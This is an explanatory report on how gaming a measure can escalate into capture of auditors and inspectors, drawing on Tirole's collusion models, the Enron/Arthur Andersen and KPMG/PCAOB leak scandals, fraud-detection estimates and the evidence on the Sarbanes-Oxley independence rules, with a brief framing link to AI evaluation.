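# Safeguards that keep the gaming of measures from turning into capture of overseers, in human institutions and in AI evaluation

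## How could gaming a measure turn into control over the people who measure?

People use measures to judge work they can't watch themselves. Parents read exam results, shareholders read audited accounts, and diners check restaurant hygiene grades. When a measure has consequences, those being judged have a reason to raise their score in the easiest way available, and sometimes a reason to win the favour of whoever does the scoring. Auditors, inspectors and regulators have long dealt with both problems and have developed a range of remedies. AI developers are now in a similar position, since test results inform decisions about which systems they release and under what limits.

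In this report, gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score should track. An overseer is anyone who measures, audits, inspects or grades another party on behalf of someone else. Capture means that the overseer serves the interests of the party it oversees, because of payment, career prospects, dependence, familiarity or corruption. A safeguard is a standing rule or arrangement meant to stop gaming from becoming capture.

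A restaurant owner who can guess the date of the city's yearly inspection might scrub the kitchen the night before and let it get dirty again the week after. This is gaming, because it raises the grade without making diners safer on ordinary days. The inspector is the overseer, and she works for the city on behalf of the diners. The owner has captured her if she eats there free all year and passes the kitchen whatever its condition.

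### Four steps of escalation

Between the scrubbed kitchen and the friendly inspector lies a scale with four steps on it.

1. Improve the reported number. The owner cleans for inspection day.
2. Alter the evidence behind it. He invents a month of refrigerator temperatures for the logbook.
3. Influence who measures. He feeds the inspector, or hints at a job for her son.
4. Change the rules of measurement. Together with other owners he persuades the city to announce every visit, or to grade the logbook and leave the kitchen alone.

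A restaurant owner can clean or forge by himself, but influence requires a second person to go along with it. A rule change alters the grade of every restaurant in the city, including those whose owners never asked for it.

American bank regulation before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 offers cases from the upper end of the scale. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, recounts how a federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, helped alter the evidence of IndyMac's condition by letting the lender backdate an injection of capital. The bank therefore looked sounder than it was and escaped extra restrictions. The Securities and Exchange Commission allowed the major investment banks to calculate their net capital with their own internal models, so the banks did part of the measuring themselves. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use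 the term "corrosive capture" for industry influence that weakens rules or their enforcement. It is harder to settle whether the banks' influence explains these decisions, and Kwak concedes that many of the deregulatory policies of the time had plausible defenders.

Gaming can lead to capture because it gives people something to hide. Once a score no longer reflects what it is meant to measure, an overseer who notices the gap has information that is worth money to the people being scored. Better measurement can also encourage capture. If the city switches to surprise visits, scrubbing the night before stops working, and winning the inspector's goodwill becomes the easier way to get a good grade.

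One step does not always lead to the next. An owner can scrub the night before each inspection for thirty years without ever offering the inspector a favor. Bribery requires an accomplice, who may refuse or talk, and it risks prosecution. An owner whose gaming succeeds may also have nothing more to ask for. The order can vary too, since a trade association can lobby for soft rules even if none of its members gamed the old ones. The open question is when an owner benefits from trying to influence the overseer.

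### Three parties and a hidden favour

The economist Jean Tirole built the standard model of this problem. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published the following year, considers a chain of three parties: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who observes the agent and reports to the principal. Tirole's examples range from shareholder, manager and worker to the economics profession, the PhD adviser and the PhD student.

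He works through the example of a factory where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal can see only that the pieces arrive. A production engineer takes a sample of fixed size, learns roughly how many are faulty and writes a report. If the principal can see every payment between the parties, the principal can simply pay the engineer a flat salary. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can tie the worker's pay to the reported faults as though he had taken the sample himself.

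A bad report costs the worker money, so if the worker and the engineer can strike a private bargain, the engineer can always under-report and the two can split what the worker saves. In this deliberately extreme example, the engineer becomes worthless and the principal does better not to hire one. Tirole points out that the result is less extreme if the principal can observe another outcome that varies with true quality, such as customer returns, and tie the engineer's pay to it.

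*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models the cost of a private bargain between a regulated firm (the agent) and the government agency overseeing it (the supervisor) on behalf of the US Congress (the principal). A firm with low costs would like to pass them off as high, because it keeps a profit as long as Congress does not know. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs, which it can hide but not fabricate. A favour worth one dollar to the agency costs the firm more, 1 + λ dollars, because bribes carry legal risk and officials value a favour such as a dinner less than its price in cash.

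The firm gains D if the agency stays silent, and the agency receives extra income s if it reports the proof. The firm cannot profitably buy silence if (1 + λ)s ≥ D, or equivalently s ≥ kD, where k = 1/(1 + λ) is the share of D that can reach the agency as a favour.

Laffont and Tirole fold the risk of legal sanctions into λ. For thinking about safeguards it helps to pull out the risk that the supervisor runs, because several safeguards work on that and nothing else. Let p be the chance that someone discovers a false report and F the penalty that the supervisor then pays. In simplified form, honesty is the better bargain for the supervisor when

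s + pF ≥ kD

Suppose a failing grade would cost the restaurant 100 (D = 100) and half of that could reach the inspector as a favour (k = 0.5). The owner can then offer her up to 50, so if nobody checks her work, the city must reward her with 50 for truthfully reporting a filthy kitchen. If there is a 20% chance that a second visit exposes a false pass, and she loses 150 if it does, her expected penalty is 30 and a reward of 20 is enough. Without second visits, a reward of 20 would also be enough if the city cut k to 0.2 or reduced the cost of a failing grade to 40.

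The condition leaves out some things that matter in practice. It treats a one-in-five chance of losing 150 as equal to a certain loss of 30, but that chance would deter a risk-averse inspector more and one who thinks she will never be caught less. Only what differs between the two reports counts towards s, so her ordinary salary is excluded. A bonus for each failure she finds does raise s, but the model assumes that she cannot invent evidence. If she can, the bonus also tempts her to fail clean kitchens. And p depends on the honesty of the second inspector, who could also be bribed.

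Since rewards for honesty cost money, Laffont and Tirole find that Congress does best partly by shrinking D. It gives the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, so that less profit depends on what the agency reports. Nobody pays a bribe in their solution, but the public is still worse off than if collusion were impossible, because it pays for the agency's reward and for the firm's higher costs. They compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the rules that exist to prevent it as the larger part under water. Counting bribes therefore underestimates the cost of capture, because it leaves out the cost of preventing them.

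Their model also gives a reason to doubt that rival pressure groups cancel each other out. When they add environmentalists who want the firm to produce less, both the firm and the environmentalists gain from keeping Congress ignorant, so their pressures add up. Consumers, who want high output, gain from the truth and so have no reason to bribe anyone. The result depends on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down, but I think people debating oversight too easily miss that a rival group helps only if it gains from an accurate report.

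### Which term each safeguard moves

The inequality makes it possible to sort the usual safeguards by what they act on.

| Safeguard | Term | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or promotion for accurate reports | s up | Makes the unwelcome truth worth reporting |
| A third party chooses and pays the overseer | s up, k down | A harsh report no longer costs the overseer a client, and the fee stops being a channel for favours |
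| Random inspection and backchecks (second, unannounced measurements that test the first measurer) | p up | Exposes false reports |
| Whistleblower protection | p up | Makes it safer for insiders to reveal what the overseer left out |
| Fines, bans and dismissal for false reports | F up | Raises the cost of getting caught |
| Independence rules, such as bans on side business and required waits before changing sides | k down | Closes the channels through which favours travel |
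| Rotation of overseers | k down, p up | Leaves less time to build trust, and a successor may find what the predecessor hid |
| Lower stakes on the measure | D down | Leaves less to gain from concealment |
| Secret or changing measures | none directly | Makes gaming harder before the overseer comes into it |

A drawback of secrecy is that it gives the overseer information worth buying, as when the audit firm KPMG obtained its own inspector's confidential plans. Another safeguard, changing who chooses and pays the overseer, had an unusually direct test in a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

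The parties to a hidden favour can't enforce their bargain in court, so they need another way to hold each other to it, and Tirole argues that long relationships provide one. He sees this as a reason for using outside consultants and rotating civil servants between posts. He also expects organisations to fall back on impersonal rules that leave supervisors little discretion. However, *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) derives conditions under which giving middle managers more discretion prevents them from colluding with the workers below them.

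A supervisor can also be paid not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, so she has no finding to misreport. They show that the principal can disregard this possibility if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Where supervision is expensive, a check that only compares an inspector's report with her notes will miss this collusion because the two agree, so someone has to inspect the kitchen again.

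### Capture without a bribe

The favours so far have been something like money, but much of the literature on regulatory capture, which studies industries and the state agencies that regulate them, is about other kinds of influence. It stems mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews the later theory and evidence, covering mechanisms such as industry jobs for regulators, lobbying with information and coercive pressure.

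Career prospects are the inducement closest to a bribe. Laffont and Tirole consider the hope of a later job with the regulated firm more pervasive than cash, and they quote a former US assistant secretary of defense, J. Ronald Fox, on procurement officers who risk a second career if they control a contractor too firmly. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a firm might prefer this route. A bribe is secret, but officials still in office can see a former regulator in a well-paid post and learn that the firm rewards leniency. In the terms of the inequality, k is high and pF is close to zero, since a job offer may break no law. They find that letting officials move to industry on conditions tied to what they reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban. Such moves are easy to document (Kwak cites 148 former staff of financial regulators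 who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010), but counting them cannot show that anyone was lenient toward a future employer.

An industry can also threaten to sue an agency or turn politicians against it for reporting honestly, which has the same effect as reducing s.

Reliance on the overseen party's information is a different problem, because the overseer may be entirely honest. Kwak draws here on the legal scholars Wendy Wagner and Nicholas Bagley. Wagner describes how interest groups bury agencies in complex submissions that the law obliges them to consider, and Bagley describes agencies that depend on an industry's data and lack the means to examine it sceptically. The inequality does not apply to such cases, because it assumes a supervisor who knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Rewards and penalties will not correct a report that its author believes, but independent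 measurement might.

The same holds for shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. Experiments give each part of this some support. Trainees in a Swiss military programme who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Participants who were given "star" status after a trivia quiz, more or less at random, got better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large financial institution in 2010. An executive introduced himself to a man who worked for the bank's regulator, mistaking him for one of the visitors, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

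The explanation is plausible, and the experiments are sound, but they involve small stakes and no regulators. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly, requiring that an industry intend to pull regulation away from the public interest and act to do so. They expect anyone who alleges capture to offer an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. A restaurant inspector who comes to think like the owner without any push from him doesn't meet this definition, though she counts as captured in the wider sense. The wider sense is more useful for designing safeguards, because diners can be harmed whether or not the owner tried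 to influence her. The stricter standard seems right for accusing a particular agency.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where influence reduces the benefits of oversight but does not eliminate them. They suspect that some weak capture exists nearly everywhere. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter argue that the older and more extreme diagnoses are no longer supported by compelling evidence. For example, a restaurant inspector who goes easy on her friends may still close kitchens that have rats, and dismissing her without a replacement would make the city's food less safe.

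## What has it looked like when auditors or inspectors were captured, and how often does it happen?

Two American accounting scandals left unusually detailed records of how people win over those who check them. In the first, an auditor went along with a client's inflated profits. Congress then created a body to inspect auditors. In the second scandal, an audit firm obtained that body's secret plans through people it hired.

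### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy-trading company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Several of Enron's finance staff had come from Andersen, including the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey. An auditor who pleased Enron could hope for more consulting work for the firm and perhaps a job at Enron.

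Enron raised its reported profits partly by selling assets to partnerships that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, Enron bought the assets back in five of seven such sales, sometimes within months. The partnerships claimed a profit on every deal, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, concluded that such transactions had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2001.

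An internal email from February 2001 suggests that people at Andersen were concerned about how Enron disclosed the partnerships. In March, Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, off the Enron work after he objected to some of the company's accounting and Enron complained about him. The Powers committee found that Andersen failed in its professional duties, both in its audits and in not warning Enron's board about weak controls over the partnership deals. CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) adds that Andersen earned $5.7 million in fees connected with the partnerships.

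In Andrews (2002), *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, Andersen's global managing partner dismissed the report as a "self-review" that shifted blame from Enron's leaders, whose bad business decisions, he said, had ruined the company. His objection to a board investigating itself was fair, but Andersen had also been auditing deals from which it earned fees.

On 22 October 2001 Enron acknowledged an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Over the next few weeks, staff in Andersen's Houston office shredded documents and deleted emails about Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on the shredding, the chairman put the damage at more than 4,000 jobs and $70 billion of investors' wealth. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing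 public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

On the four-step scale, Enron improved the reported number and then reached the third step, influence over the measurer. The fees explain why Andersen might have yielded to Enron, and Bass's removal is the closest thing to direct proof that it did. Destroying evidence belongs to the second step, but here the overseer did it, to hide its own work. The independent audit was the safeguard that failed. In the previous section's inequality, s was negative because an honest report put next year's $52 million in fees at risk.

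### KPMG and the stolen inspection list

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors re-examine a sample of each large firm's audits and keep the sample secret until they notify the firm. In 2013, they found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits they examined at KPMG, one of the four big firms left after Andersen's fall. That was 46%, up from 34% the year before. Most of what follows comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order in which KPMG admitted the facts.

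KPMG responded partly by recruiting Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Its vice chair for audit called this a "top priority", according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018), which set out the original charges. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied its list of KPMG audits to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. He started at KPMG in May. Over lunch on his first day, colleagues asked him about the coming inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within days he had handed over the list of 46 audits. The PCAOB had announced fewer than half of them by then.

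By the time that list arrived, KPMG had already locked the workpapers, the files that record what the auditors checked, for all but two of the audits, so it could do little with the list. Sweet's superiors told him to explain to some of the audit partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could prepare their answers. He also passed the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the next year's list.

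Sweet then pressed KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who was still a PCAOB inspections leader. On 11 May he told her he would give her résumé to his boss, and the next day she sent him a confidential document he had asked for. About two weeks later, the SEC alleged, she told the PCAOB's ethics staff that she was withdrawing from all KPMG work so she could seek a job at the firm. Her recusal kept her from inspecting KPMG, but she still leaked again in June, before joining the firm in August.

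The most useful leak came from Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, who was aggrieved at missing a promotion. He learned of the decision in March 2016, and later that month he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. KPMG had already issued its opinions on these companies' accounts, but audit standards allowed 45 days to assemble the final file, so the workpapers could still be changed. Middendorf and his colleagues had a team review the files of seven banks on the list and suggest revisions. One partner, David Britt, concealed the reason by telling others that the review was routine work on all 35 banks in an internal quality programme. Investors gained nothing from the revisions because they already had the opinions.

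KPMG's inspection results improved sharply. Inspectors had often criticised its audits of banks' loan-loss allowances, the sums that banks set aside for loans they expect to go bad. In 2016 they had no comments on the general allowance, and they singled out two of the bank audits because they wanted to understand why they had gone well. A firm that games its score this way needs its overseer's help again the following year. Thomas Whittle, the partner responsible for inspections, began to worry that without another leak the deficiencies would return and KPMG would struggle to explain why.

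After the scheme came out, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks' audits for the same cycle and found deficiencies in the loan-loss work of six. Ten audits are too few to give a precise rate, and the banks were not a matched comparison group. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that KPMG's work had improved as much as its score.

In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 planned inspections. The SEC alleged that he was by then looking for a job at KPMG. These audits were still under way, so the firm had far more room to change them, and Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". One audit partner suspected a leak after Sweet warned her, and her concerns reached the firm's management. Ho reports in *To Send a Message, PCAOB Fines Former KPMG Vice Chair $100,000* that the vice chair for audit, Scott Marcello, had known of leaks in both years. He escalated the matter only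 a week after learning of the new list, when two partners told him they would report it if he didn't.

KPMG therefore reached the third step, and it used its influence over inspectors to take the second step more effectively. It captured three employees but not the PCAOB itself, which repeated the inspections once it knew. Secrecy failed as a safeguard, and it had made the list worth stealing. KPMG gained its influence mainly through jobs, although in 2016 Wada's resentment seems to have been enough. No effective waiting period separated Sweet's work inspecting KPMG from his work for it. The safeguard that worked was an insider's willingness to speak up, after about 21 months of leaks.

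KPMG's $50 million penalty in 2019 also covered a second scandal, in which its auditors shared answers to internal training exams, including exams for training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier failed audit. Until late 2015, some had also edited the web link to an exam to lower the pass mark, and a few passed with less than a quarter of their answers right. Insiders exposed the leak, but nobody reported the answer-sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before the investigation began, so we can't assume that insiders will usually report misconduct.

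The criminal convictions were all eventually undone. Prosecutors charged six people, of whom Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. A jury convicted the other two, Middendorf and Wada, of wire fraud in March 2019, and the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Wire fraud requires the theft of property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case that confidential regulatory information of this kind is not property. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains that the government then conceded it had not proved its case, and the appeals court sent the case back for dismissal. By March 2024 the trial court had also vacated the convictions of the four who pleaded guilty, as Bloomberg Law's *One-time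 PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports. Holder had already served eight months in prison.

None of the six convictions still stands. The facts KPMG admitted and its penalty are unchanged, but an inspector who leaks a list today is less likely to be punished for wire fraud than the 2019 sentences suggested.

### How much fraud stays hidden?

The schemes at Enron and KPMG became famous because they failed. An auditor who keeps a client's secret never appears in a court record, so a collection of scandals can't show how common capture is. It may also mislead readers about what capture looks like, if clumsy schemes are the ones that surface.

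When Andersen collapsed, all its clients suddenly had to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) searched them for the next Enron. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this scrutiny to estimate part of what ordinarily stays hidden. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud that emerged among them shows how much usually goes undetected.

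The calculation needs two assumptions. Andersen's clients must have committed fraud at the same rate as other companies before the collapse, and the extra scrutiny must have exposed all of it. Then

share of fraud normally detected = (rate of revealed fraud at other companies) ÷ (rate of revealed fraud at former Andersen clients)

Dyck and colleagues studied US companies with more than $750 million in assets, 353 of them former Andersen clients and 2,404 clients of other auditors. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They used four measures because lawsuits, enforcement actions and corrected accounts each reveal different misconduct.

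| Measure | Cases in the test | Share normally detected | Companies later caught, average year | Implied total, average year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 13.5% | 40% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| SEC enforcement cases | 59 | 52% | 2.6% | 5.1% |

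The last column is the share of companies later caught divided by the share of misconduct normally detected. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two detection rates most, because they cover the kinds of misconduct a new auditor is likely to find. Their main estimate combines the two and puts the share of corporate fraud that is detected at only a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Applied to the lawsuits, that rate implies that about 10% of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

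The 10% figure comes from applying the detection rate for one kind of misconduct to another. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47% gives about 7%. Dyck and colleagues defend the higher figure by arguing that 47% is too high, because new auditors would rarely uncover, say, a secret price-fixing deal. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that such deals stay hidden exactly as often as false accounts do.

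The first assumption holds up fairly well. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting, Andersen's clients looked no worse than others in 1998–2000. When the researchers repeated the test for 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. But the ratio for lawsuits was still 0.63, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

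Some of the estimates are based on very few cases. Auditors exposed 21 frauds, which works out to seven among the former Andersen clients and 14 among the rest. Leaving out communication and transport companies raises the detection rate estimated from these frauds from 29% to 59%. The estimate from corrected accounts varied much less, staying between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region the researchers left out.

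Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of fraud a lower bound because the new scrutiny may have missed some, in which case the true detection rate is even lower. About a quarter of former Andersen clients kept the same audit partner, who took the account to a new firm. The estimate could also be too high. Nervous new auditors may have corrected borderline accounting that they would have accepted from another firm's former client, which would make hidden misconduct look more common than it was. The lawsuits also ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone intended to deceive.

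The study measures fraud by companies, so it can't give a rate of auditor capture or even a firm upper limit. A company can deceive an honest auditor, and an auditor willing to overlook problems may never encounter any. The study does weaken the idea that Andersen was uniquely corrupt. If its clients behaved like other firms' clients, either the whole industry faced the same pressures or the worst problems were concentrated in particular offices. Dyck and colleagues cite some evidence for the second explanation. A 2009 study by Krishnan and Visvanathan found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office than among clients of its rivals' Houston offices.

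### Does small misreporting grow?

Whittle's fear of losing his leaks suggests that gaming can create a need for more gaming. In accounting, this happens mechanically. A manager who books January's sales in December starts the new year short of those sales, so to show growth again he must book even more of the following January's sales early.

In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) found this pattern in 36 of 49 companies that the SEC had disciplined for false accounts. The median misstatement grew by 18% from the first year to the second and by another 26% in the third, although few cases lasted that long. They argue that it often began with optimism. After the last honest year, the companies' underlying profits fell about as much as those of similar companies (38% against 31%), but their managers reported as though better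 times were coming. When they didn't come, the managers had to confess or misstate more.

The other 13 cases, in which the SEC saw personal gain as the main motive, showed no such growth. These managers began with serious deception in a very bad year and continued even as business recovered. In a summary of the paper, Schrand and Zechman place Enron in this group, so the best-known example of a corrupted audit doesn't fit the pattern of gradual escalation. The sample probably also exaggerates escalation, because a manager who overstates profits slightly and then has a good enough year to make up the difference will seldom attract the SEC's attention, whereas a misstatement that keeps growing is likely to.

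Psychologists have tested the idea on individuals, with conflicting results. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and colleagues found that small transgressions make larger ones easier, because people excuse what they have already done. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that a reminder of the risks just before an opportunity to cheat could prevent cheating. But in four bribery experiments, described in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis and colleagues found that participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had worked up to it through minor acts. Köbis suggests that people may prefer to take a large benefit once rather than behave badly repeatedly.

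The two findings may be compatible if cheating on a task grows by habit while bribery depends on opportunity. KPMG's conduct showed some of both, since colleagues questioned Sweet on his first day and used the leaks more boldly each year. However, the stakes in these experiments were small, and no participant risked a career.

None of this research follows the same people from gaming a measure to capturing an overseer. Schrand and Zechman track the size of misstatements but not how managers treated their auditors, and the experiments on bribery don't begin with a gamed score. Even at KPMG, the order of events was less clear than the four steps suggest. In April 2015 the firm engaged its consultant to predict the inspections, and in the same month Sweet, who had a job waiting at KPMG, copied the PCAOB's files.

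## What did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbid, and did it make auditors more independent?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. Congress kept the auditee-pays model, in which a company chooses and pays the firm that checks its accounts, but added an overseer for auditors and limited auditors' other dealings with their clients.

### An overseer for the auditors

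Before the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another's work. Title I of the Act gave that job to the PCAOB and set rules to keep accountants from running it. Exactly two of the five board members must be current or former certified public accountants, and neither may chair the board without having been out of practice for at least five years. No member may take money from an audit firm, except a fixed pension. A levy on public companies pays for most of the board's work, so it doesn't depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

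The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. It can also fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. In the first section's inequality, inspections raise p and these penalties raise F.

Title I is weaker on people who leave the PCAOB. It bars former board members from practising before the PCAOB for a year and allows a similar ban of up to a year for former staff, but it doesn't stop an inspector from joining a firm he has just inspected, as Brian Sweet did. The board is also exposed to political pressure. The SEC appoints its members, and under the Act could remove them only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, so the SEC can now replace them at will.

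### Limits on what else an auditor may be to its client

Section 203 makes the partners who lead an audit rotate. The other main independence rules work on money, appointments and jobs.

| Section | Rule | Channel it narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | An auditor may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, financial systems design, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management or recruitment services, investment services, or unrelated legal and expert services | Side work as a reward for leniency | Tax work and other unlisted services |
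| 202 | The audit committee, a group of board members, must approve the auditor's services in advance | Private deals between managers and the auditor | The committee can say yes, and it can approve small unplanned services after they begin |
| 301 | An audit committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor | Managers' power to dismiss an awkward auditor | The money is still the company's, and managers can still lobby the committee |
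| 206 | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year | A senior job as an immediate reward | Junior posts, and senior ones after a year |

The company must also provide whatever funding the committee decides the audit needs, as Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Audit Requirements* explains, so managers can't underfund an audit. PolicyRisk's summary of the same part of the US Code adds that the committee can hire its own advisers and must give employees an anonymous way to report accounting concerns.

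These rules would have only partly protected Andersen's independence at Enron. Section 201 would have ended Andersen's internal audit work there. Section 206 would not have affected Richard Causey, who left Andersen in 1991 and became Enron's chief accounting officer years later. Even if Andersen had sold Enron only audits, it would still have risked losing the audit fee by displeasing Enron.

Section 301 stops managers from making that threat, provided the audit committee really makes the decision. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, interviewed 30 experienced auditors, who described audit committees as more active and expert than before, but many still saw management as the driving force in appointing and dismissing auditors. Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Lennox and colleagues (2015), in *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and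 Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence during the Post-SOX Period*, found that companies tended to pick audit firms where their executives had once worked.

### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

In early 2001 the SEC began to make companies publish what they paid their auditors for non-audit services, which let researchers test whether these fees affected financial reporting. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used about 3,000 of the first disclosures to study discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates and that a statistical model of the business can't explain. Companies with higher non-audit fees had larger discretionary accruals and more often only just reached the profit that analysts expected, which suggests that managers were adjusting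 their reported profits. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used a harder test of independence, which was whether auditors would issue going-concern warnings. An auditor should issue one when a company may not survive the coming year, but clients dread them. Among 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 received their first such warning, and companies that paid their auditors high non-audit fees were no less likely to get one. DeFond and colleagues think auditors feared lawsuits and a ruined reputation more than they wanted the fees.

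Both results could be true. An auditor might let a borderline estimate pass, because nobody is likely to sue over it, and still insist on a warning about a company that could be bankrupt within months. But the first result did not hold when Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted for how well each company was performing. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, they found no link between non-audit fees and accruals that raised profits.

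Later work also gives little support to the list of services in section 201. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, examined companies that had to correct their published accounts. Companies that bought systems design or internal audit from their auditor, both of which the Act bans, were not reliably more likely to have to make corrections. Companies that bought tax services, which the Act permits, were less likely to. The only category of non-audit services linked to more corrections was a catch-all for unspecified services.

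These studies make it hard to argue that consulting fees routinely corrupt audits. They are less informative about rare disasters, because a few captured auditors barely change an average across thousands of companies. Larcker and Richardson (2004), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance*, found a link between accruals and the non-audit share of fees in only about 8.5% of their sample, and governance at those companies tended to be weak.

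Current fees may also be the wrong thing to measure, since an auditor who hopes for consulting work has a reason to be lenient before the client pays for any. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, found signs that, before the Act, audits were weaker at companies that bought more nonaudit services from their auditor the following year.

### Auditors who go to work for their clients

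Companies hire former auditors partly because they are good at accounting, so any harm to the audit is hard to separate from the benefit of a competent finance department. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found that companies where a former partner of the audit firm had become an officer or director had larger unexplained accruals and more often barely met analysts' forecasts. Lennox (2005), in *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms*, found that auditors were more likely to give a clean opinion to a company whose executives had come from the audit firm. But Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005), in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality*, compared companies that hired finance executives from their auditor with companies that hired them elsewhere and found no difference in the quality of reported earnings.

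All three studies use data from before the Act, so they can help show whether the movement of staff is a problem, but not whether a one-year wait solves it. The wait may do little. The penalty falls on the audit firm, which loses the client, so a company can hire the partner at once if it is willing to change auditors. An audit manager can also take a more junior post at the client and move up later. A year is a short delay in a career, and someone who hopes to work for a client in three years has the same reason to please it now.

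### Does inspecting auditors improve audits?

There is better evidence for PCAOB inspection. Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused to let American inspectors in. This allowed Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, to compare auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that blocked them. After inspections began, the auditors subject to them issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' internal controls more often than the other group. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

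Governments didn't block inspectors at random, and something else may have changed in the more open countries at the same time. Even so, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of audits before and after 2002, because companies in both groups had American listings and faced many of the Act's other rules. Because the study measures exposure to inspection, some of the improvement may have come from auditors who expected a visit but had not yet had one.

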